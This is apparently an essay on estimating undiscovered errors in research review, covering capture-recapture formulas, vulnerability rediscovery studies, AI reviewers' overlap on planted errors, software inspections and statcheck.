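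| When comments join | Number of orders | New errors found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 60 |
| After the author's recheck only | 1 | 42 |
| After replication only | 1 | 30 |
| Last | 2 | 21 |

The average for comments is

(60 + 60 + 42 + 30 + 21 + 21) / 6 = 39.

The same calculation gives 30.5 for replication and 16.5 for the author's recheck, and the three add up to 86. Dividing the credit for each error equally among the channels that would find it gives the same result more quickly. This is a reasonable way to share a prize, since no channel loses credit merely for being slow.

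The Shapley value is a poor guide to whether a channel should be kept. Suppose moderating comments for a year costs as much as catching 30 errors is worth. Comments have a Shapley value of 39, which makes them look worth keeping, but without them only 21 more errors would go uncaught, so on these figures the forum would be better off closing them. The gap between a channel's Shapley value and the number of errors only it catches is widest for complete duplicates. If two copies of an AI checker find the same 71 errors, each has a Shapley value of 35.5, but either one could be removed without missing any errors.

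### One hundred planted errors

The catch rates above are invented. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured how much real catches overlap by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and giving the papers to a range of AI systems. In an early version, the errors were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. To make the test harder, Litvak also deleted information, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

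GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort found the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times did not turn up additional errors, but running a different model often did.

The results for Refine.ink, another commercial tool, depend heavily on the measure used. It found 57 errors, and five other systems found more. But it was strong on methods, statistics and internal consistency, and it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding both commercial tools raised the total only to 93, so Refine.ink added at most two. At about $50 a paper, or $500 for all ten, that is at least $250 for each extra error. Someone who already runs all the general-purpose models would probably not buy it, but someone who runs only GPT-5.5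 might.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged their absence. If the eleven systems in Litvak's main results had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed a given error about one time in 6,500. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven errors out of 100. Their misses were therefore far from independent, and adding more such systems would probably not have helped much with omissions.

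Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 criticisms of the ten papers, and somebody would have to read all of them to benefit from its 71 catches. An AI judge matched the criticisms to the planted errors, and a person only spot-checked the matches, so small differences between systems mean little. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer models may rank differently. The overlap is the more useful result, although it may differ for natural errors.

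### How often two parties find the same vulnerability

Software security researchers have studied duplicate finds for years because governments sometimes keep vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to manipulate a computer) secret to exploit them. Keeping a flaw secret is riskier if someone hostile is likely to find it too.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often at least two parties had reported the same vulnerability, mostly limiting the count to flaws of high or critical severity.

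| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android operating system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so the lead was often short.

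*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, gives a much lower estimate. It covers 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities) from a private research group that had kept most of the flaws secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, compared with 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months in the other study.

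The studies differ mainly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two parties who reported a flaw to the software's maker. Ablon and Bogart counted only matches between the public and one skilled group, which wanted flaws it could exploit. Such groups may look for different flaws and use different methods. Automated testing, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes, often finds different flaws than an expert reading the code does. The RAND sample is also much smaller, and most of its flaws were in software whose code is not public.

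The RAND data are unusually informative about lead time because the private group mostly kept its finds to itself, which let Ablon and Bogart see how long the flaws stayed out of public view. When someone reports a flaw, the maker fixes it, and nobody learns how long the next finder would have taken. Using the 127 exploits with suitable records, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter would become public within 1.5 years and half within about five years, while a quarter would last more than 9.5 years. Others may have found some of the flaws earlier and also kept quiet, so the true time to a second find could be shorter.

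The share of flaws that others rediscover also grows with the length of the period studied. Over 14 years, outsiders disclosed about 40% of the flaws in the RAND data. An editor who asks whether readers would have found an error "anyway" should therefore specify a time frame.

Alignment research has different errors and different readers, so neither set of percentages applies to it directly. But the gap between the studies suggests that how often people find the same flaw depends a good deal on who is looking. Several people could probably find an error that any careful reader would spot, but there may be only one person who could find an error that takes a rare combination of skills.

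### Why public threads hide duplicates

Even in software, where companies keep detailed records of reports, many duplicate discoveries go unrecorded. Herr and colleagues note that people have little incentive to report a vulnerability again once it is public. Their count therefore covers mainly the period between the first report and the release of a fix, which in some projects may be as short as a week. The records can also omit discoveries made close together. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Google had found one Chrome flaw internally before the fix, and the public evidence of this is a remark in the bug's comment history.

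Some apparent duplicates are not independent finds. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues put Chrome's rediscovery rate at 12.57% within 60 days. They later found that some of these duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automated tests. After removing these, they put the rate at 9.5% within three months.

Forum threads are worse for counting duplicates because comments are public immediately. A reader who had already noticed the same error gains nothing by repeating the point and may upvote the comment instead. Readers whom the comment persuaded also upvote it, so the votes don't show how many people had found the error themselves. Several people had seen parts of the flaw in the Botvinick post, but this is known only because some of them said so in the thread.

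Readers may also wait for someone else to go first. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* readers have all noticed an error, and each would benefit from a correction, but writing the comment would cost a fifth of that benefit. If they all reason alike and can't coordinate, each comments with a probability *p* that makes the others indifferent between writing and waiting:

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.2.

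If two such readers notice an error, each has an 80% chance of commenting, and the chance that neither does is 4%. If ten notice it, each has a 16% chance of commenting, and the chance that nobody does is about 17%. So an error can be more likely to go unreported when more people have noticed it. Real readers vary more than the model assumes, and some enjoy correcting people, but the model helps explain why silence on a popular post is weak evidence that the post is correct.

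Hidden duplicates make the first commenter look more important than they were. In the example with 100 errors, two or more channels would find 45 of the 86 errors caught, and only one channel would find each of the other 41. If each first report stops everyone else from reporting, all 86 will look like sole catches, and comments will appear to have 60 sole catches instead of 21. A forum could recover some of the missing reports by letting readers mark that they had already noticed an error, although some would probably claim to have noticed errors they had missed.

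### What a duplicate catch is worth

Duplicate catches can be useful because a second find can confirm the first. Suppose one passage in ten contains an error, and a reader flags 60% of the faulty passages and 5% of the sound ones. A single flag is then right 57% of the time. If a second reader of the same ability independently flags the same passage, the chance that it contains an error rises to 94%. The second flag adds much less evidence if both readers share a misconception. Repeated finds can also help set priorities. Herr and colleagues suggest that, when two flaws are equally severe, companies should first fix the one in software with the higher rediscovery rate, because somebody else is more likely to find it.

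Having several channels also gets errors found sooner, which matters when people rely on the work. Suppose commenters find their 60 errors as soon as the posts appear. Without comments, 21 of these would have stood for the whole year, and another channel would have found the other 39 after six months on average. Comments therefore prevent 21 × 12 = 252 error-months (one error standing for one month) in the first group and 39 × 6 = 234 in the second. Nearly half of the first-year benefit comes from errors that other channels would have found anyway, and the marginal contribution at the end of the year leaves out that part.

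A channel that duplicates another's findings is also useful as a backup if the other fails. Removing comments alone would lose 21 errors, and removing replication alone would lose 14. Removing both would lose 56, leaving only the 30 errors that the author's recheck finds. The combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses because comments and replication both find another 21 errors that the recheck misses. Several channels can also weaken at the same time without anyone deciding to close them, for instance if the number of new papers grows too quickly for commenters and replication teams to keep up.

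## Estimating unseen errors from the overlap between reviewers

When two reviewers check the same text independently, the overlap between the errors they find helps to estimate how many they both missed. The less their lists overlap, the more errors probably remain. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and have used it for more than a century to estimate animal populations. Software engineers have tested it on documents with a known number of mistakes, where it usually underestimated the total.

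### Two proofreaders

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, asked how many misprints remain after two proofreaders have separately read the same book. Suppose reviewer A finds *a* errors, reviewer B finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists. Let *N* be the unknown total, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that A and B find any given error. Then, on average,

*a* ≈ *pN*, *b* ≈ *qN* and *c* ≈ *pqN*.

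The expression for *c* holds only if A's success with an error makes no difference to B's, which Polya called an essential assumption. Multiplying *a* by *b* and dividing by *c* removes both unknown chances:

*ab* / *c* ≈ (*pN* × *qN*) / *pqN* = *N*.

Together the reviewers have found *a* + *b* − *c* different errors. Subtracting these from the total leaves

unseen errors ≈ (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) / *c*.

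If reviewer A finds 12 errors and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

B's list also serves as a test of A. A found 6 of the 10 errors B found, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If the 12 errors A found are 60% of the total, the total is 20. By the same reasoning, B's catch rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Together the two reviewers found 16 of the estimated 20 errors, or 80%. Estimating these rates required only the two lists, so nobody had to plant errors.

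The formula is much older than Polya's article. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) recounts that Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and that Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl. It is usually called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A biologist might catch 12 fish, mark them, put them back, and later find marks on 6 of the next 10 caught. According to Cut-the-Knot's *Proofreading Example*, a reader told Polya's journal that Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949, and that demographers used it to count events such as births and deaths.

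### When the overlap is small

The estimate is sensitive to chance in the overlap. With 12 and 10 finds, one fewer shared error raises it from 20 to 24, while one more lowers it only to 17. Because of this asymmetry, *ab*/*c* tends to be too high on average when the numbers are small. In 1951 Chapman proposed a correction:

*N* ≈ (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*c* + 1) − 1.

In the example, this gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4. In the table, the reviewers' lists stay at 12 and 10 errors and only the overlap changes.

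| Errors in common | Different errors found | *ab*/*c* | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 46.7 |
| 1 | 21 | 120 | 70.5 |
| 0 | 22 | Undefined | 142 |

When two reviewers find only one or two of the same errors, gaining or losing one match by chance can halve or double the estimate. Chapman's formula still gives an estimate when there is no overlap, but that estimate depends mostly on the 1s he added to the counts.

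Even an overlap of six leaves a lot of uncertainty. A standard formula puts the standard deviation of Chapman's estimate at about 3, so the true total could easily be anywhere from 16, the number already found, to about 25. Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's formula gives roughly the most probable total, which can be well below the average of all the plausible totals. When both people search for everything, they recommend estimating the unseen errors as

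(*a* − *c* + 1)(*b* − *c* + 1) / *c*.

In the example that is 5.8 unseen errors instead of 4, with a standard deviation of 5.3.

Webster and Kemp give real examples of very high and very low overlap. In a medical literature review, one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 in common. Together they found 271, and the formula gives an estimate of about four missed, give or take 2.5. In an epidemiological example, lists of 21 and 19 women had only one name in common. The estimated total is 219 with Chapman's formula, 399 with Lincoln-Petersen, and 438 with Webster and Kemp's own formula, which gives no defined standard deviation in this case.

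In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2026) proved that *ab*/*c* becomes reliable as the number of errors grows. For reviewers with catch rates of 60% and 50%, the proof guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth at least 95% of the time only if the text has more than 25,000 errors. This guarantee is very cautious, since the usual large-sample approximation suggests that about 64 errors would be enough. Even that is roughly ten times the number that Bianchi and colleagues estimated for a typical machine learning paper, so reviewers would usually have to pool results from many papers or posts.

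### How the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that both reviewers face the same fixed set of errors, that somebody matches their reports correctly, that the reviewers work independently, and that every error is equally easy to find. If any of these assumptions is false, the estimate can be too high or too low. In the table, the true total is always 20, and if the assumptions held, the reviewers would find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common.

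| Problem | A finds | B finds | In common | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author fixes half of A's errors before B reads the text | 12 | 7 | 3 | 28 |
| Nobody notices that two of B's reports match A's | 12 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Someone wrongly matches two pairs of different errors | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Each list includes three false alarms | 15 | 13 | 6 | 32.5 |
| B copies three errors from A | 12 | 13 | 9 | 17.3 |
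| A and B concentrate on different kinds of error | 12 | 10 | 2 | 60 |

If an author fixes errors during the review, B can't find the ones already fixed, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. New errors distort the estimate less. If the author adds a section with four errors before B starts, B will find about 12 of the 24 errors now present, and the estimate will be 24, which is correct for the version B read.

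Matching reviewers' findings is hard because two people may describe the same mistake differently or notice it in different places. Missed matches make the estimate of unseen errors too high, and false matches make it too low. False alarms also usually make it too high, because reviewers seldom report the same nonexistent error, though two who share a misconception might.

Deciding whether reviewers found the same error would be very difficult in alignment research, where many errors are conceptual. In the Botvinick case, Shah, Hubinger and Nevan each objected in different terms. Someone could count their objections as one error that three people found or as three errors with no overlap, and the estimated total would depend almost entirely on that choice.

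When nobody can match the reports, there is another approach. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, use only the number of defects that each of two inspectors finds in each of many items. If the inspectors' counts tend to rise and fall together, they are probably finding many of the same defects. The average number of defects per item is then

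(A's average count × B's average count) / covariance of the counts,

where the covariance measures how closely the counts move together. This takes a lot of data. In simulations with 10 defects per item and catch rates of 40% and 70%, estimates from 100 items had a standard deviation of about 2.5. The formula also assumes that defects fall at random, so that the variance in the number per item equals the mean. Forum posts differ in length and quality, so their errors probably vary more than that. If the variance were twice the mean, the formula would give half the true number.

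Reviewers who work together tend to find the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. Reviewers who specialise find different ones, which makes it too high. Dependence doesn't require any contact, since two people with the same training may find the same errors easy. If *p* and *q* vary from one error to another, the expected overlap is

*N* × (average *p* × average *q* + covariance of *p* and *q*).

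The covariance is positive when the errors that are easy for A to find are also easy for B. The overlap is then larger than independence would predict, so the estimate is too low. The covariance is negative when errors that are easy for one reviewer are hard for the other, and the estimate is then too high. If either reviewer has the same chance of finding every error, the covariance is zero and the formula works. But two lists provide only three counts, which are just enough to calculate *N*, *p* and *q* and not enough to test whether the covariance is zero.

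### Easy and hard errors

Positive covariance is probably the usual case, because an error that is obvious to one careful reader is often obvious to another. Suppose two reviewers, working without contact, check a text that has ten easy errors and ten hard ones. Each reviewer finds each easy error with probability 0.9 and each hard error with probability 0.1.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
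|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each reviewer finds | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Both find | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| At least one finds | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.8 |
| Neither finds | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2 ≈ 12.2 errors. The reviewers have found 11.8 on average, so they would conclude that almost none remain, although they have missed about eight. Each reviewer would also appear to catch 82% of the errors, when the true rate is 50%.

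If someone could sort the errors by difficulty, the formula would work for each group, giving 9 × 9 / 8.1 = 10 easy errors and 1 × 1 / 0.1 = 10 hard ones. In a single review, however, the reviewers would usually find no hard errors in common, leaving that group's estimate undefined. The sorting would also have to rely on something other than how many reviewers found each error.

Statisticians noticed this problem soon after Polya's article. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, criticised a model in which a reader has the same chance of detecting every misprint, and warned that its conclusions can be "extremely misleading" if the chance varies. Webster and Kemp give a similar warning about items that are much harder to find. Both searchers may miss nearly all of these and so think their search was thorough. Webster and Kemp still recommend making the estimate, because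 a lower limit on what the search missed is better than no figure.

Errors that no reviewer can see don't affect the estimate, because they don't change *a*, *b* or *c*. The omissions that every AI system missed in Litvak's test were errors of this kind, at least for those systems. The estimated total therefore includes only errors that these reviewers, or others like them, had some chance of finding.

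### Chao's lower bound

With more reviewers, one can drop the assumption that all errors are equally easy to find. The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1987 how to calculate a minimum for the number of unseen errors. Suppose *k* reviewers of equal ability work independently, exactly one of them finds *f*₁ of the errors, and exactly two find *f*₂ of them. Then, on average,

unseen errors ≥ ((*k* − 1) / 2*k*) × *f*₁² / *f*₂.

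If many errors are on only one list and few are on two, most errors must be hard to find, and there are probably many that no reviewer found. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which states that the square of the average of *xy* is at most the average of *x*² times the average of *y*². If an error has probability *p* of being on any one list, the chance that none of the *k* reviewers finds it is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chances that exactly one or two do are proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) and *p*²(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 2). For any single error, the square of the second expression equals the product of the first and third. When each expression is averaged over errors of different difficulty, the square of the second average is at most the product of the other two, which gives the bound.

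The bound still requires independent reviewers and correct matching of errors between their lists. If reviewers specialise, more errors will appear on only one list, and the estimated minimum can exceed the true number of unseen errors. Unequal ability can also raise the estimate slightly, as in the example with 12 and 10 finds, where the formula gives 4.2 unseen errors instead of 4. In a small sample, chance can raise or lower it.

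### The same data, different totals

A minimum may be the most that overlap alone can establish. In each case below, three equally able reviewers work independently. On average, one reviewer finds 2.7 errors that the others miss, exactly two reviewers find another 2.7, and all three find 7.3. (The numbers of errors are averages, so they needn't be whole.)

| Errors, with each reviewer's chance of finding them | True total | Errors nobody finds |
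|---|---|---|
| 6.4 errors at 100% and 7.2 at 50% | 13.6 | 0.9 |
| 8.5 errors at 94% and 5.9 at 34% | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 errors at 90% and 10 at 10% | 20 | 7.3 |
| 10.3 errors at 89% and 41.3 at 2% | 51.6 | 38.9 |

Chao's formula gives a minimum of 0.9 unseen errors, which is exactly right when half the errors are moderately hard to find and the rest are impossible to miss. The same results are just as likely if 39 errors remain, most of them extremely hard to find. Repeating the exercise on a thousand similar texts would not distinguish the four cases, because their average results are the same.

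A fourth reviewer would help separate these cases, since each predicts a different number of errors found by all four. But other mixtures, with three levels of difficulty, would fit the new results equally well. The statistician William Link showed in 2003 that this is a general problem. Several reasonable assumptions about how the chance of detection varies can fit the same observations almost perfectly and still imply very different totals, even when the sample is very large.

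The choice of formula therefore matters a good deal. *Estimator selection for closed-population capture* (1998) notes that some of the standard models have several formulas, with no objective basis for choosing one for a particular data set. Knowing how much the chances of detection vary doesn't settle the choice either. In *Evaluating Estimators of the Numbers of Females With Cubs-Of-The-Year*, Cherry, White and colleagues simulated counts of female grizzly bears in Yellowstone and found that the amount of variation in the chance of seeing each bear was not enough to describe its effect on the estimates.

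### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have studied how large these biases are in practice. In a software inspection, several people read a design, a requirements document or some code and list its defects. The team then decides whether to inspect it again. In 1992, Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs proposed using capture-recapture to inform that decision. They reported on 13 inspections, most of which had found between 20 and 50 defects. Nobody knew the true totals, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is weak support, because the inspectors had not seen the defects they missed.

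Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, used a text with 38 planted grammar and spelling errors. The ordinary estimate was too low. Separating the errors that more than 40% of the readers had found from the rest improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Separating the errors that only one reader had found made it too high. In a later experiment on computer code, the estimates were consistently too high, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly every defect.

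The most detailed test is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). It uses data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which 25 software professionals, each working alone, read requirements documents for an automated teller machine, a parking garage and two pieces of satellite software. Counting the versions used in each experiment separately, there were eight documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The defects were real mistakes from the documents' development, which the researchers had put back in. Two people merged the inspectors' lists so that different descriptions of the same defect did not count twice.

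Briand and colleagues then formed every possible team of two to six inspectors for each document and compared the estimated number of defects with the known number. The table shows the median error of three estimates for the smallest teams.

| Estimate | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that all defects and all inspectors are alike | −36% | −28% |
| Allows inspectors to differ in ability | −45% | −34% |
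| Jackknife, which allows defects to differ in difficulty | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the estimate for a document with 20 defects would typically be between 10 and 13. The real shortfall may have been larger, because the known defects did not include any that everyone had missed during development. Chao's method came closer on average, but it sometimes produced extreme estimates, and the worst for a team of three was 15 times the true number. With fewer than four inspectors, it produced no estimate for about 13% of the teams.

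The results were much better with four or more inspectors. Estimates that allowed for differences in how hard errors were to find had median errors of 5% to 16%, and also allowing for differences between inspectors helped little. Briand and colleagues recommended using at least four inspectors and the jackknife. With *k* reviewers, the simplest jackknife takes the number of errors found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* of the number that only one reviewer found, which is three-quarters of that number for four reviewers. The inspectors were all experienced, so differences in ability might matter more in a mixed group.

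Briand and colleagues found that scaling up estimates that are usually too low did not work for individual documents. Under this correction, an organisation whose past estimates were 52% too low would divide new ones by 0.48. The correction often left estimates that had been far too low still too low, and it made those that had been roughly right too high. For two inspectors, it also made the variance of the jackknife estimates 3.7 times as large.

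Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, drew a different conclusion from this work, citing it as evidence that existing estimates were "far too unreliable". *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on defects that arose naturally in requirements documents for a course project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Briand and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged for themselves how much an inspection had caught, and their median error was zero. Individual judgements may still have been inaccurate, but a formula should at least do better than asking the reviewers.

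*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations favoured the same jackknife estimator, and that the field needed more experience of using the method in practice. The evidence comes mainly from experiments, and it is unclear how well the estimates would guide decisions in an organisation with deadlines.

### Comments in a shared thread

These formulas are unreliable for existing forum comments because readers who can see each other's comments are not independent. Suppose that, working separately, reader A would find 12 errors in a post and reader B would find 10, with 6 in common, but B arrives after A has posted all 12. For the same readers, post and errors, the estimate then depends on how B comments. If B comments only on errors that A missed, the thread will show 12 errors from A, 4 from B and no overlap, so *ab*/*c* is undefined. If B also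 endorses A's whole list, the lists will have 12 and 16 errors with 12 in common. The estimated total is then 12 × 16 / 12 = 16, so the readers appear to have found every error.

A comment can also change what later readers look for. It may lead them to check nearby passages more closely, or it may start a debate about one assumption that distracts them from the rest of the post. These effects may increase or reduce the overlap, so there is no simple way to correct the estimate for them.

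One could treat a thread as a serial inspection, in which each reader looks only for errors that earlier readers missed. If two equally good readers report 12 and then 4 new errors, the drop suggests that each catches two-thirds of the errors left to find, for a total of 12 / (2/3) = 18. But this requires knowing that the second reader was as good as the first and read the whole post as carefully. Forums don't record who read which parts, or who searched a post and found nothing. A drop in new comments could mean that fewer people are still reading.

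### A proposal for sealed parallel review

The protocol proposed below adapts the design of the software inspection experiments to forum posts. Nobody has yet shown that it works for alignment research.

1. An organiser picks posts at random before they go public and saves a fixed copy of each. Picking popular or controversial posts would produce an estimate only for posts of that kind.
2. At least four people review each post. They should have varied backgrounds and should not have commented on a draft or discussed the post with one another.
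3. Everyone reads the whole post, uses the same definition of an error and has the same amount of time. Nobody stops after finding a fatal flaw.
4. Each reviewer submits a sealed list. For every error it gives the passage, the reason the passage is wrong and how much the error matters. Reviewers also record how long they spent and any parts they could not assess.
5. After the deadline, the organiser opens all the lists at once. Two people who did not review the post separately decide which reports describe the same error, without knowing who wrote them. They publish any disagreements and calculate the estimate both ways.
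6. The author responds, and an independent expert removes the false alarms. Disputed errors remain in a separate category.
7. The organiser publishes the post, the lists and a table of who found what, along with Chao's lower bound, the jackknife estimate and a measure of their uncertainty.

Suppose four reviewers find 30 different errors in a set of posts. One reviewer alone finds 14 of them, exactly two find 8, exactly three find 5, and all four find 3. Chao's formula gives

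(3/8) × 14² / 8 ≈ 9.2 unseen errors,

for a total of at least 39, while the simplest jackknife gives 40.5. The four reviewers made 57 finds in all, or about 14 each. Allowing for chance, the group's catch rate is therefore at most about 77% and the average reviewer's at most about 36%. Because the method gives a minimum number of errors, it can show that a catch rate is low but can't show that it is high. Adding a few planted errors would provide a partial check on the estimate, especially if they include kinds that the reviewers might all miss.

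At the $500 to $2,000 that the Alignment Journal plans to pay each reviewer, four reviews would cost $2,000 to $8,000 per post. A forum could afford this for a small sample but not for everything it publishes. A journal whose referees already write their reports separately could do it for less, although it would have to ask them to list every error they find instead of just enough to support a decision. AI reviewers would cost less still, but several runs of one model should count as a single reviewer, since in Litvak's test repeated runs found no additional errors.

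Public comments could then test the estimate. If the estimate from the sealed lists is about nine remaining errors and commenters find fifteen that no reviewer reported, the estimate was too low. If commenters find only three, the estimate could still be right, because commenters may also miss some of the remaining errors.

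## Comparisons that can show what would have been missed

Sealed parallel reviews require new reviewers for every text. Comparing how many errors people found in existing work that received different amounts of scrutiny can take less work. The comparison is informative only if the scrutiny varied for reasons unrelated to how many errors the work contained. Something close to this happened in late 2001, when the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen forced about a fifth of large US public companies to find new auditors. Investors, journalists and the new auditors examined these companies' accounts unusually closely, mainly because Arthur Andersen had audited them.

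### Two unknowns and one count

For any piece of work,

P(correction) = P(error) × P(found given error).

This shortens the earlier correction formula by assuming that every error someone finds leads to a public correction, so the last term is the catch rate. As with Forums A and B, very different error rates can produce the same number of corrections. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, by Buechel and Muehlheusser, describes the same problem in any setting where outsiders can see only the misbehaviour that is detected.

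Suppose a forum picks posts at random to send to extra readers, and 12% of those posts receive a correction, compared with 4% of the rest. Because chance decided which posts got the extra readers, both groups should contain errors equally often. The error rate then cancels out:

(error rate × catch rate with extra readers) / (error rate × ordinary catch rate) = 12% / 4% = 3.

The extra readers triple the catch rate. No catch rate can exceed 100%, so the ordinary rate is at most a third, and at least 12% of posts must contain an error. The comparison doesn't determine either rate. With and without the extra readers, the rates are 100% and 33% if 12% of posts contain an error, but 30% and 10% if 40% do.

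The calculation fails if moderators instead send extra readers to posts that look doubtful, because those posts might be three times as likely to contain an error. The figures would then be the same 12% and 4% even if the extra readers found nothing that ordinary readers would have missed.

### Detection-controlled estimation

Economists who study law-breaking face the same two unknowns, because inspectors' records list only the violations they found. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed a method that estimates both factors together. One equation predicts whether a violation exists, using facts about the person or firm. A second predicts whether an inspector finds it, using facts about the inspector. If *p* is the chance of a violation and *q* the chance of detecting it, then in the simplest version

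P(inspector finds a violation) = *pq*

P(inspector finds nothing) = (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*).

The second line treats each clean record as either an honest case or a missed one. A computer then searches for the values that make all the records together most probable.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied a version of this to US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of 1982 and 1985 tax returns that allowed for an examiner finding only part of the evasion on a return. The evasion equation included income, tax rate and type of business. The detection equation included the examiner's grade and a separate term for each of the 43 examiners in each year who had at least 15 cases. The average examiner found about half of the evasion, so the true total was about twice what the audits uncovered. Differences between examiners explained at least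 as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers.

The comparison between examiners is more reliable than the 50% figure. Suppose examiner A finds evasion on 30% of a set of returns and examiner B finds it on 15% of a similar set. A detects evasion at twice B's rate, but A may have caught all of it, if 30% of people evaded tax, or only half, if 60% did. Feinstein showed that if the evasion and detection rates both follow a particular exponential formula, the data can determine only their product. Other formulas can separate the two rates, but the results then depend partly on the choice of formula. In effect, the method assigns high detection rates to the best examiners in the data and rates everyone else against them. The best examiners' estimated detection rates ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model. If even those examiners missed half the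 evasion, the estimates for all examiners would be too high.

Feinstein's estimates could be checked against the IRS's own. In 1976 the IRS had certain returns examined again by people with access to records that auditors did not normally see, and they found considerable evasion that the first audits had missed. The IRS used this result and some smaller studies to scale up its figures. For individuals who filed returns in 1982, its method gave an estimate of $46.2 billion in lost tax, and Feinstein's gave $47 billion. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have little in common. But one of Feinstein's models implied that examiners caught overstated deductions less often than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and ought to be easier to check. Feinstein called these estimates "somewhat troubling" and urged caution about absolute rates.

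To use this method, a forum would need to record something that affects how closely people read a post but not how many errors it has. The day of posting might work, if authors don't save their best work for busy days. The forum would also need to record who read each post, which forums don't usually do.

### Journals that adopted statcheck

When journals introduce a check at different times, or only some introduce it, researchers can compare how the journals' errors change. Statcheck makes this fairly easy. The program extracts statistical results from an article and uses the other reported numbers to recalculate each *p*-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. It then flags any reported *p*-value that doesn't match.

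*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) studied two psychology journals that had made statcheck part of peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. It matched them with two that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The data covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistical results from before and after the change.

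To see how such a comparison works, suppose that inconsistent results fall from 10% to 4% at journals that adopt the program and from 10% to 8% at the others (these figures are invented). The effect of the program is then

(10 − 4) − (10 − 8) = 4 percentage points.

The subtraction removes improvements that would have happened anyway, provided the adopting journals would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the others. Nuijten and Wicherts used a preregistered regression version of this comparison. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply at the statcheck journals, and so did the more serious ones that affect whether a p-value falls below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

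This design has a big advantage over counting corrections because Nuijten and Wicherts ran the same check on all the articles, so an error counted whether or not a reader had noticed it. The main threat is that editors who adopt statcheck may also be keen on other reforms. If a journal starts asking for data and code in the same year, the estimated effect of statcheck will include the effect of that change too. The large number of results doesn't help much, because they come from only four journals, two of which adopted statcheck.

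The program's own faults also affect the result. It can't recognise *p*-values that researchers have properly adjusted, for instance because they ran many tests, so it tends to flag those papers and to pass papers that left out a necessary adjustment. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) rejects the comparison some people have made between statcheck and a spell-checker. A fall in flags could therefore overstate the improvement if authors learned to report results in whatever form the program accepts.

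Even if statcheck caused the whole decline, readers can't tell from published articles how it did so. Referees may have caught more inconsistencies, or authors who knew about the check may have run it themselves before submitting. A journal could separate the two effects by running statcheck on every manuscript as it arrives. A fall in errors in submitted manuscripts would mean that authors were preventing them, and any further fall between submission and publication would be due to review.

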